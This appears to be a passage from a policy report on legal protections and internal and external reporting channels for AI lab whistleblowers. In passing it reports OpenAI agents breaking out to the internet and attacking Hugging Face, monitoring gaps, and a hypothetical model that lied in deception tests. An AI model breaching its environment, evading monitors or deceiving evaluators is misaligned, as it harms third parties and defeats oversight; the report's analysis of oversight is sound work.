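Employers' strongest objection concerns trade secrets. An official who receives a log could lose it or pass it to someone careless. The bill limits this risk by not protecting disclosures to the press or watchdog groups. It could go further by copying SB 53, which exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before sharing them with other parts of government. These rules address the objection better than a narrower definition of danger would, because serious warnings can contain secrets too.

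Employers may also fear false alarms, because a reasonable-belief test protects an employee even if she turns out to be wrong, and an agency with few AI specialists could receive more reports than it can assess. A casualty threshold such as California's screens out minor complaints, but it also means an engineer must estimate deaths and damage before she knows whether the law protects her, usually with less information than the official who would receive her report. The tests of likelihood, timing and seriousness screen out vague fears without requiring her to estimate a number. They seem better suited to confidential reports to an official, because a mistaken report takes up some staff time, while a report that is never made may lead to far more harm.

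Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but object that it helps only after someone has spoken. It would make an NDA unenforceable against a protected report, but would not penalize a lab merely for asking staff to sign one, whereas the SEC can do so under Rule 21F-17. They also find it unclear whether the bill would stop a lab from taking back a whistleblower's equity, and suggest adding a sentence expressly forbidding this.

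### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) sets a minimum that every member state must write into its own law. It protects people who learn of breaches of EU law through their work and have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. A breach can be conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it, and people may also report a breach that is very likely to happen. Employees can report inside the organisation or go straight to an authority.

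The directive covers listed areas of EU law, such as product safety, data protection and network security. Article 87 of the AI Act adds breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. An engineer who raised a warning in June therefore had to connect it to one of the older areas. Since August, she can argue that an insecure test breaches the developer's duty to assess and reduce the serious risks of its most capable models, and report it to a national authority or through the European AI Office's reporting tool.

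The timing of the test could defeat that argument. Kodama and Chen note that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. If the engineer's agents ran on an unreleased model, the lab could say that the Act did not yet apply to that model. This would be a serious gap, since labs run many of their most dangerous tests before release.

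National laws may give an employee more protection. Ireland protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, and France protects reports of a threat to the public interest. In both countries, an employee can report a danger without naming a breach of EU law. Germany's law mostly lists types of legal violation, so the same warning could be protected in Dublin or Paris but not in Munich. If a country has not yet added the AI Act to its own whistleblower law, there is also some doubt about what an employee can enforce in its courts, even though Article 87 has taken effect.

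Labs that signed the EU's Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks (broadly, large-scale risks from the most capable models), if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it. The promise applies even if no law was broken, and its wording does not limit it to employees in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco whose lab has signed could cite the promise, but she probably could not sue over it, because it is part of how a company shows regulators that it complies with the AI Act.

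#### Going public

The directive protects someone who goes to the press or posts information online if she has already reported to an authority and the authority has not taken appropriate action in time. She does not need to have reported internally first. An authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. If the engineer had reported to an authority on 10 June, she might have had to wait until 10 September, two months after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

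She can go public sooner if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence. A test scheduled for next week that could disrupt a hospital would be a good case for the first exception, while an official's slow reply about a test with no date would be a poor one. Neither exception protects her if she has no breach to report under the directive, though a broader national law may cover her.

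### The United Kingdom

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 matters most to staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. One is a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. A worker needs no minimum length of service.

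In a 2004 case about a suspected legal breach, a tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A British engineer would therefore be unwise to say only that agents might conceivably reach a hospital. However, she has to show likely danger rather than likely injury. If a test will probably give agents access to equipment that patients depend on, she can argue that the test endangers those patients, even if the agents will probably not interfere with the equipment.

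Of the three reports, the one to her manager is the easiest to protect. For a report to an official to be protected, she must make it to a "prescribed person", one of the regulators and other bodies on a government list. She must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that her information is substantially true. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive for risks to people from work activities, the Information Commissioner for data protection, and Members of Parliament for any matter that another listed body covers. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, was not on the list in 2025, so an engineer who shared her log with it would have had to meet the stricter conditions that apply to telling a newspaper.

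Those conditions are still easier to meet than any in the American laws above that apply to private-sector staff. The engineer has already told her manager much the same thing, so she may tell a reporter if she reasonably believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances. A tribunal would consider how serious the danger was, how the employer responded, and whom she chose to tell. She could more easily defend giving a summary to a specialist reporter than posting the full log online. She would lose protection if she committed a crime by speaking, for instance by revealing an official secret.

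### What each law does for the engineer

The table assumes that she works where each law applies, reasonably believes hospital systems are at risk, and knows of no breach of law.

| Law | Belief required | Manager | Official | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | If she is a covered employee and meets the threshold | Same conditions; attorney general or federal authority | No |
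| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Breach of law | No | No | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Substantial and specific danger | Yes | Yes, normally after telling the employer | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Substantial and specific danger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53; also the state emergency agency | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Certain frauds or breach of SEC rules | No | No | No |
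| Dodd-Frank | Breach of securities law | No | No | No |
| Federal contractor laws | Substantial and specific danger | If the manager deals with misconduct | Probably, if the lab has a federal contract | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Probably | Yes | No |
| EU directive | Breach of listed EU law | Not for a lawful danger | Not for a lawful danger | Not for a lawful danger |
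| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Health or safety likely to be in danger | Yes | Yes, if the matter is in the body's remit | If reasonable |

The engineer's protection depends heavily on where she works. In New York or Chicago, she has clear protection for two of her three reports. In San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, she depends on an untested reading of SB 53, a promise in the lab's framework, or a federal contract. A lawyer could tell her which applies, and she should ask before speaking to the official, because she might still be able to choose a recipient the law covers.

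### Contractors and unpaid testers

Protection also depends on whether the person who finds the fault works for the lab. SB 53 protects employees and does not mention contractors. The Illinois Whistleblower Act excludes people who control their own work, run an independent trade, and work outside the employer's usual business or premises. New York's law is broader. Counsel Stack's *§ 740. Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* includes former employees and individual contractors who have no employees. A freelance tester in Brooklyn could therefore have protection that a colleague doing the same work in Oakland lacks.

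Sources disagree about whether the pending federal bill would cover contractors. Legal 500 says it would cover independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues describe covering contractors as an improvement in the defence-bill version. Any final law should state whether it covers contractors, since labs hire outside specialists for some of the tests most likely to reveal a danger.

Unpaid testers have even less protection. Suppose a university researcher tests a lab's model for free and finds that its agents can escape from their environment. The lab can close her account, which her research may depend on, under its terms of service. Most American whistleblower laws protect a person's employment, so they would not treat this as retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues contrast these laws with the SEC's whistleblower programme, which has long paid awards to outsiders. The researcher could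 qualify for an award only if her finding also exposed a breach of securities law.

The EU directive protects the widest range of people, including the self-employed, volunteers, unpaid trainees and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. A volunteer whom a lab invites to test a model would have a reasonable claim to protection if she reported a breach. A member of the public who probed the same model from an ordinary account probably would not, because she did not learn of the problem through work for the lab. British law covers many agency workers and some contractors, but usually not volunteers.

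Staff of an outside evaluator such as METR fall between these groups. METR employs them, so it may not punish them for a legally protected report, but a lab could end their access or decline to renew its contract with METR. Ryan Greenblatt was one step further removed when he read OpenAI's logs, because he was a contractor to METR, not an employee. A law that barred labs from withdrawing access in response to a protected report would help evaluators more than a wider definition of "employee". The law would have to let a lab cut off someone who had stolen data or endangered its systems, but the lab should have to show that this was the reason.

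## Reporting inside the company

An engineer who reports a danger to her manager usually takes less legal risk than one who reports it to a journalist, and the manager may be able to fix the problem that day. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first raised the problem within their organisation. This suggests that few people start by reporting externally, but it can't show how often internal reports work, because it leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem.

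### How a report moves through a company

Suppose a lab's newest model passes a test of whether it deceives people, but an evaluator discovers that the results omit 40 of the 200 runs. The model lied in most of those 40. Her team lead chose which runs to count, and the launch is in twelve days.

The first stage is intake, when she has to find someone to tell. Her team lead would be judging his own work, so the company needs someone outside her chain of command to take reports, such as a lawyer, a safety officer or a director. If the reporting form offers only "harassment", "fraud" and "breach of law", she may conclude that the company doesn't want to hear about a misleading test.

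She may also want to hide her name. An unsigned note would do that, but investigators couldn't ask her which runs are missing. Better systems, often hosted by an outside firm, give her a case number and a password so that she and the investigators can exchange messages. The details in her report can still identify her, however. If only four people have seen all 200 runs, the team lead will soon guess who complained. The investigators can make guessing harder by requesting the raw data from several tests at once, as they might for a routine check.

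The employee needs proof that she made a report, but copying the test results to her own computer could get her dismissed. The reporting system should therefore send her a dated receipt with a one-line summary that contains no secrets, and the security policy should let her keep the receipt at home.

Someone then triages the report, deciding how urgent it is and who should handle it. A human resources specialist might mistake it for a quarrel between colleagues, and a team that handles cases in order of arrival might not reach it until after the launch. Whoever triages the report should first ask whether harm could occur before a normal investigation ends. If it could, they should send the report the same day to someone who can delay the launch.

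An investigator needs access to the full results, the skill to interpret them, and no stake in the outcome. Few people at a lab have all three, because those who understand the test tend to work with those who ran it, and nearly everyone holds shares. A lab can put a lawyer from outside the research teams in charge and have an evaluator from another team advise. They should copy the logs before they speak to the team lead, in case he deletes something. They still have to speak to him, because a software fault may have spoiled the 40 missing runs, in which case he was right to leave them out.

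If he had no good reason, someone has to decide whether to repeat the test and delay the launch. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date is a poor choice to make that decision. Even if a senior executive makes the final decision, the company can require that person to sign a short statement of the risk and the reasons for accepting it. The decision should also come before the launch, in this case within about a week.

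The company then owes the evaluator an answer. It can tell her what it found and what it changed without revealing how it disciplined her team lead. If she hears nothing, she can't know whether the investigation is slow or has been abandoned, and she may go to a regulator about a problem the company has already fixed.

Finally, the employee should be able to appeal to a director who took no part in the decision. An appeal shouldn't stop a launch automatically, since anyone could then hold up a product by filing one. But the director needs to read the appeal before the launch and have the authority to order a delay.

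### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. A covered employee may use it if she believes in good faith that the lab is creating a catastrophic danger, as the act defines it, or has broken the state's frontier AI law.

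Every month, the lab must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report.

The monthly updates are an improvement because a lab needs a two-way messaging system to send them to anonymous reporters. The quarterly briefings make it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them.

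But the law leaves much of the process to the lab. It doesn't define "reasonable", specify who must investigate, set a deadline for finishing or provide an appeal. A lab that wrote "still under review" every month for a year might well comply. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, only the risk staff whom the act protects from retaliation can use the channel.

An employee can use the channel if she reports in good faith, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported fear could therefore send a report and have no protection if the lab worked out who she was. The exception for accused officers is also narrow. If a report accuses the chief executive, the officers who work for him still receive it, and one of them might tell him.

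Quarterly briefings are also slow compared with modern incidents. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that by 26 May 2026 OpenAI's models had reached the internet and one of its teams had noticed. If a member of that team had used the anonymous channel that day, and OpenAI had already held its second-quarter briefing in April, the company could lawfully have waited until 30 September to tell its directors, 81 days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

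### What five labs have published

Much of what outsiders know about the labs' reporting channels comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains the answers, which date from November 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered at least some of the questions. The published answers include none from Meta.

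OpenAI published its full policy in October 2024 and a revised version in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to report anything that might break a law or company policy, or seriously endanger the health or safety of customers, the public or the company. An employee can therefore report a danger that breaks no law, and doesn't have to estimate how many people it might kill. Employees can report anonymously at any hour through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024.

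Anthropic had not published a policy when it answered the survey. It has since released one on breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under documents it had not released. Reports go through a system run by NAVEX, which sells reporting hotlines. Outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to use it. In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic promised that staff could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the framework, and that reports about that officer would go to the board. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other routes for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting improvements.

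Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and on internal policies that outsiders can't read. xAI reported only a non-public policy. Meta disclosed minimal information about its reporting system and did not publish the policy, according to a table in AIWI's *AI Companies* that predates Anthropic's release.

| Lab | Public document | Concerns covered | People protected from retaliation | Deadlines |
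|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Breaches of law or policy; serious health or safety risks | Current employees and contractors | None |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Framework breaches; other concerns under other policies | Also former staff, research partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower | No answer |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Breaches of law or framework; other safety concerns; pressure to stay silent; misleading statements | Same as Anthropic | Reply in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 |
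| Meta | Minimal disclosure | Not in the survey | Not in the survey | Not in the survey |
| xAI | None | Breaches of law | No answer | None |

The last two columns and much of the third are based on the companies' own answers. If those answers are accurate, Google DeepMind has the best deadlines, and its staff may also take a report to the company's leaders or a regulator if the company misses one. But few outsiders can check this, because the deadlines are in internal documents.

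All four companies that answered said their investigators could examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval. xAI's other answers make its claim hard to rely on. It said its compliance or legal department was responsible for the system, and its list of people who can receive reports included managers, lawyers and human resources but no director. A company lawyer might therefore have to investigate the chief executive, who can probably fire that lawyer.

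The promises about retaliation also differ. Google DeepMind said its policy forbids seven specific forms of it, including bad performance reviews, blacklisting within the industry and legal action. OpenAI said its general ban covers whatever the law counts as retaliation. xAI said its policy names none of the seven forms and sets no penalty for managers who retaliate. Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported having a written procedure for investigating retaliation complaints, but OpenAI did not report one.

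Even a generous policy may not give an employee anything she can enforce in court. AIWI explains that American employment contracts usually preserve the company's right to dismiss people at will, and that internal policies rarely override that right. A lab could make the promise in its policy binding by putting it in the employment contract.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the board audit committees of companies listed on an American stock exchange to let employees complain confidentially and anonymously about accounting. Google's parent and Meta have had such channels for years, and Anthropic needed one when it listed in November 2026. The rule doesn't cover complaints about dangerous models, but a listed lab could use the same channel to send safety reports to its directors.

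### Gradings and the campaign for publication

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), from the same month as the institute's survey, grades eight AI companies from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Its criteria include whether investigators can exchange messages with anonymous reporters, whether an outside provider runs a channel, and whether the people a policy covers can easily read it. Four companies scored 10 for two-way anonymous reporting and three scored 0. Only two scored above 0 for a channel run by an outside provider. The grades predate Anthropic's release and OpenAI's revision, and they measure written policies, which may differ from how companies handle reports.

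AIWI had begun pressing companies to publish their policies that summer, at a National Whistleblower Day event in the US Capitol. It asked for the complete policies, including who is protected, how investigations work and how staff can report outside the company. OpenAI was then the only major lab to have published its policy. One company, which The Information did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was preparing to publish by December 2025, and OpenAI's revision followed in January. Both companies also had to prepare for SB 53, so the campaign may deserve only part of the credit.

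Publishing an internal reporting policy helps people who can't safely ask questions about it. A job candidate can compare two labs' policies before signing a contract, and an employee can show the policy to her own lawyer without handing over an internal document. Publishing the policy seems unlikely to expose any legitimate secret.

AIWI also wants companies to publish results, such as how many reports they received and what happened to them. None of the six companies in its table did. NAVEX's customers received a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees in 2024. At that rate, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff would file about 83 a year, probably mostly about pay or colleagues rather than models. If a lab of that size received only five, its directors should ask whether staff are unaware of the channel or afraid to use it. Annual totals would rarely identify anyone, though a lab might have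 to combine the rarer categories of report.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could ship on time. The employees say no additional security measures followed. This account comes from DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times story based partly on messages the newspaper had seen.

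Two employees also told the paper that staff had raised similar concerns for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage everyday safety. They said the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security.

The public has not seen the emails, and the employees spoke without authorisation. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, though that doesn't make the messages less genuine. It is unclear how specific the warnings were. A warning like "we should monitor more" gives an executive less to act on than "agents in this training run can reach the internet".

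Nothing published suggests that the two employees used the Integrity Line. They took their concern directly to people with authority, as OpenAI's policy encourages staff to do where possible. The executives received the warning and replied, so the failure was in how they handled it. They answered a question about risk by citing the schedule. If the two employees' account is complete, nobody investigated whether the monitoring was adequate, and the people who wanted the tests finished on time also decided whether to slow them down.

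Better monitoring might have made a difference. According to Constantin, when OpenAI later replayed the incident with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI ran that test itself and already knew what to look for, so monitors built in the spring might still have missed the agents. But the result suggests that the employees had identified a weakness worth fixing.

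House Democrats who had asked OpenAI about the attack wrote in October that its August reply did not mention the warnings. A company can easily leave the people who predicted an incident out of its account unless their reports are on a record that directors can read.

Outside researchers described similar trouble. In September 2026, the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history. The foundation's Patrick Wardle said the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company and its security chief. OpenAI fixed the bug and paid the group $500. A reporting channel should not depend on personal contacts, since a junior employee may not know anyone senior enough to help.

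OpenAI could have made the two employees' warning harder to dismiss by requiring the executives to record what monitoring was in place, why they considered it sufficient and who accepted the remaining risk. It could also have sent the matter automatically to the board's safety committee if the executives refused to add monitoring. The committee might have agreed with the executives, but it would have decided knowing that two employees objected.

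### Whether internal reporting prevents harm

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published the best-known study of internal reporting in 2020. NAVEX gave them records of more than a million reports by employees of listed American companies. They compared how heavily companies used their reporting systems with the lawsuits and fines that followed, allowing for differences such as size. Companies whose use was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

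The study links more internal reports to fewer lawsuits, although many managers would expect the opposite because complaints look like a sign of trouble. This gives managers a good reason not to discourage reports in order to improve their numbers. But the study can't show that the reports caused the drop in lawsuits. Managers who listen may receive more reports because staff trust them, and face fewer lawsuits because they treat people well. A company could double its reports by advertising the hotline and get no benefit if it ignored the reports. We also can't learn much about catastrophes from ordinary lawsuits, because catastrophes are too rare for this kind of comparison.

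Internal reporting also carries risks for the employee. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who had reported internally brought over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally first, they would bring about nine in ten of the cases even if both routes were equally risky. To compare the risks, researchers would also need to count the people who reported without facing retaliation.

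There is very little public evidence on lab employees themselves. Tomek Korbak's former colleagues at OpenAI may well be afraid to raise concerns, but what a few of them told him doesn't show how common that fear is. A useful survey would ask staff whether they could find the channel, whether they would use it to report a senior manager, and what happened the last time they used it. An outside organisation would have to run it, because people who distrust the company's hotline will probably distrust its questionnaire too. It would also need answers from people who are content with the channel. If only 30 of 3,000 employees responded and 20 of them said they were afraid, the result wouldn't show whether two-thirds of all staff felt the same way.

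### Whether internal audit should receive reports

Many large companies have an internal audit department, which checks how well the company manages its risks and reports to the board instead of to senior executives. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI labs should have one, and that it could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

He bases the argument on a common model of risk management with three lines. At a lab, the first would be the research and product teams, which create the risks and must manage them. The second would be specialists, such as the safety, security and legal staff, who advise and challenge those teams. The third would be internal audit, which takes no part in the work it checks.

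An auditor outside the launch process would have suited the two OpenAI employees. She couldn't have forced the executives to improve monitoring, but she could have told the board that the executives had turned down a request for it because of the schedule. Unlike a hotline, an auditor can also sample closed reports and check whether the promised fixes were made.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on its staff's ability to spot bad practice. The last problem is serious at a lab, where someone trained to examine purchasing controls may see nothing wrong with 40 missing test runs. The department would need to borrow or hire people who understand model evaluations. To limit capture, the board's audit committee should appoint the head of internal audit, set her pay and approve any decision to dismiss her. Paying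 her in cash would remove her interest in the share price.

Labs have promised little of this so far. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and seven scored zero for involving internal audit. Some of those seven may have internal auditors that their frameworks don't mention, since large listed companies normally have them, but those auditors may work only on finance.

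If internal audit handled every report, it could no longer give the board an independent opinion on how well the channel works, because it would be reviewing its own cases. It would be better for a safety or legal office to handle ordinary reports and send internal audit a copy of each. The auditors would investigate only reports about senior executives or about that office, and an outside firm could review how they handled those cases.

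## Reporting outside the company

Suppose the evaluator who found the 40 missing test runs has used her lab's reporting system and appealed to a director, and the launch is still going ahead. She has to decide whom to tell outside the company. Some recipients can force the lab to hand over the full results but might not understand them, while others would understand them in an afternoon but have no power over the lab.

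| Recipient | What it can receive | Secrecy for the source | Technical skill | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Catastrophic dangers; suspected breaches of law | Confidential hotline | Mostly lawyers | Sue the lab |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | No public-records access | Some, in cybersecurity | Alert other officials |
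| SEC | Breaches of securities law | Strong, by statute | Finance and law | Subpoena, fine |
| Congress | Anything | Depends on the office | Varies | Ask questions; committees can subpoena |
| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act | Anonymous mailbox | High | Demand documents, test models, fine |
| AI security institutes | No dedicated employee channel | Ask first | High | Test models, advise |
| Her own lawyer | Almost anything | Legal privilege | Usually low | Advise, report for her |
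| AI Whistleblower Initiative | Questions without secrets | Anonymous, but no privilege | Recruits experts | Advise, refer |
| Journalist | Anything | A promise, with some legal backing | Varies | Publish |

### Channels for companies and channels for employees

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports mainly from labs. A lab reporting a critical safety incident must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The evaluator's missing runs don't fit this kind of report, because nothing has gone wrong yet, and SB 53 wouldn't protect her for reporting there.

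The attorney general is the better choice for her. The office runs a whistleblower hotline, and its staff must keep the caller's name and employer confidential during their first review. Only the attorney general can sue a lab under SB 53. From 2027 both offices must publish anonymised annual summaries, which should give the first official indication of how many lab employees have come forward.

The European Union also separates the two kinds of report. Labs send their incident reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general models. In November 2025 the Commission opened a separate online tool for people who work for or with a model's developer and suspect a breach of the AI Act. They can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through a secure mailbox. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been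 able to demand documents, test a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No other recipient in the table combines so much skill with so much power, but an American employee who uses the tool takes a legal risk. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials, and sending technical details to Brussels might also count as an export. She could probably say that the published results omit a fifth of the runs, but she should talk to a lawyer before attaching the prompts.

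### Federal agencies and AI institutes

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) explains that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration investigates the hazard, while the Labor Department handles retaliation against the person who reported it. No federal agency has the job of investigating hazards from AI models, so an employee has to find one whose remit covers part of her problem. If AI agents have broken into someone else's computers, the FBI can warn the victim. If the lab has misled its customers, she can go to the Federal Trade Commission.

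The SEC protects whistleblowers' identities better than any other federal agency. The law forbids it to reveal them except in limited circumstances, and whistleblowers can stay anonymous even to the SEC if a lawyer files for them. But SEC staff may not be interested in a report about a dangerous model unless the lab has deceived investors.

The Commerce Department has in-house AI safety researchers. Under the White House's voluntary review scheme, labs may give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, CBS News reported. If the evaluator's lab has done so, the government's testers could easily check a tip about the missing runs by repeating the deception test themselves, but they couldn't order the lab to delay its launch. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar skills and also can't block a release. Neither organization exists to take reports from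 lab employees, so the evaluator should ask how it would protect her identity before she gives her name.

### Congress and the November order

A single member of Congress can write to a company and publicize its answer or failure to answer, while a committee can subpoena documents and witnesses. No law generally requires a member's office to keep a private employee's identity confidential, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, even if they read a confidential document aloud. The evaluator should therefore agree on terms with the office before she sends anything.

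On 20 November 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which applies to federal contractors and their subcontractors, so any lab that sells to the government may have to comply. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) explains that contractors must immediately tell the White House and their contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their "communications or work with the executive branch". They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. Agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of companies that don't comply, or barring those companies from new contracts.

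The order places no duty on individual employees. The National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) notes that the two whistleblower laws for contractors' staff still protect reports to members of Congress and representatives of its committees. An executive order can't override those laws, and no agreement or company policy can waive the rights they give. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) adds that the order isn't self-executing. Agencies have to pass its requirements on to contractors, and the government's guidance on how to do this has no deadline. An engineer who tells a committee on her own initiative that a test endangers hospitals doesn't have to notify the White House or her employer.

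Her position is less certain if the committee contacts her first. The order doesn't define a "congressional request", so a lab might decide it must report a call from committee staff to one of its engineers. The whistleblower laws also have a narrow exception for an employer that punishes someone because an official gave it a mandatory and lawful instruction to do so. The National Law Review notes that no court has decided whether an instruction under the order could qualify.

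The contractor laws protect an employee who speaks to Congress only if she discloses evidence of danger or certain kinds of wrongdoing. An employee who simply explained how her lab and the White House had discussed model testing might have no protection under them, and the order covers this sort of communication.

The order may frighten people who are entitled to speak. A cautious legal department could tell staff to send all contact with Congress through its lawyers, and employees might think this includes their own reports. Labs could avoid this misunderstanding by stating that the procedure covers only requests to the company. The order may not last. The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) quotes Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, calling the order "blatantly unlawful". Democrats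 take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their committees plan closer oversight of federal contracts.

### Journalists

A journalist can act on any kind of concern within days. Vox's reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements made the company back down in about a week, faster than any regulator was likely to act. California's constitution stops courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source, but no federal statute does.

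A journalist's refusal to name a source won't protect the source if the lab's logs show who opened the document. Mark MacGann leaked the Uber Files, a large collection of the company's internal records, by carrying hard drives and papers to journalists in suitcases. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes him warning that surveillance of employees now makes this impossible. Investigators have asked some OpenAI researchers to unlock their personal phones.

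Wilson and colleagues quote from an anonymous survey of AI employees. One thought telling a journalist anonymously might work best for an urgent and serious concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. Another knew of no government channel and believed using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. A few quotations can't show how common these views are. The second employee may well have been wrong about the law, and a short talk with a lawyer could have cleared that up.

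### Asking for advice without giving away secrets

What an employee tells a lawyer to get legal advice is privileged, which means a court normally can't make either of them reveal it. The privilege usually covers a first meeting, even if she never hires the lawyer. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, documents she had no right to take, or advice she seeks in order to commit a crime. She may lose the privilege by writing from a work account. She also needs her own lawyer, not one of the lab's.

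Few employment lawyers could tell her whether leaving out a fifth of a test's results is normal. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a service, Third Opinion, for questions of that kind. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) announced it that December, when AIWI was still called OAISIS. According to *Launching Third Opinion*, a post introducing the service, its founders developed the idea with a former lab insider after talking to more than 50 people in the field. It is free, and AIWI's *Third Opinion* sets out the procedure:

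1. The employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and doesn't identify her or her lab.
2. She submits it through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from, and receives a code for logging back in.
3. AIWI's staff refine the question with her, often in an anonymous voice call, and agree on what sort of experts to approach.
4. The experts accept confidentiality terms before they see the question.
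5. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions.
6. It deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

The evaluator could ask when it is acceptable for a lab to leave runs out of a deception test, and what the lab should disclose if it does. She shouldn't mention "40 of 200 runs", because her team lead would recognise the numbers. An expert might reply that it is normal to exclude runs spoiled by a software fault, if the team sets the exclusion rule before it sees the results. She could then check whether her team lead did that.

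But her launch is twelve days away, and in AIWI's worked example the experts take about three weeks to answer. AIWI can try to hurry them, but it doesn't promise that she will stay anonymous, that it will find an expert, or that the expert will be right. A court could also order AIWI to hand over any conversation it hasn't yet deleted. The service's greatest limit is that the experts can't judge her evidence, because keeping the service safe means not showing it to them. There are no public figures on how many people have used Third Opinion or what they did afterwards.

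An employee who is still worried can turn to an organisation that offers privileged legal advice. AIWI keeps a list of these organisations and helps people find money for legal fees. Whistleblower Aid provides legal representation, and AIWI says about half of Whistleblower Aid's cases are in the technology industry. Psst accepts concerns about conduct that may be legal and has a small support fund. AIWI's *Contact Hub* says that most such organisations have no AI specialists of their own, so AIWI offers to supply experts. It would be best for the lawyer to engage the expert, because privilege often extends to someone who helps a lawyer understand the facts.

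Support organisations can also bring together people who don't know about each other. Wilson and colleagues argue that Boeing could dismiss its whistleblowers one at a time because each had seen a separate hazard and didn't know about the others. At a lab, one person may know about an odd log entry and another about a missing test. Someone they both trust could see the connection, as long as neither has to reveal a secret before lawyers are involved.

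### Whether to report inside first

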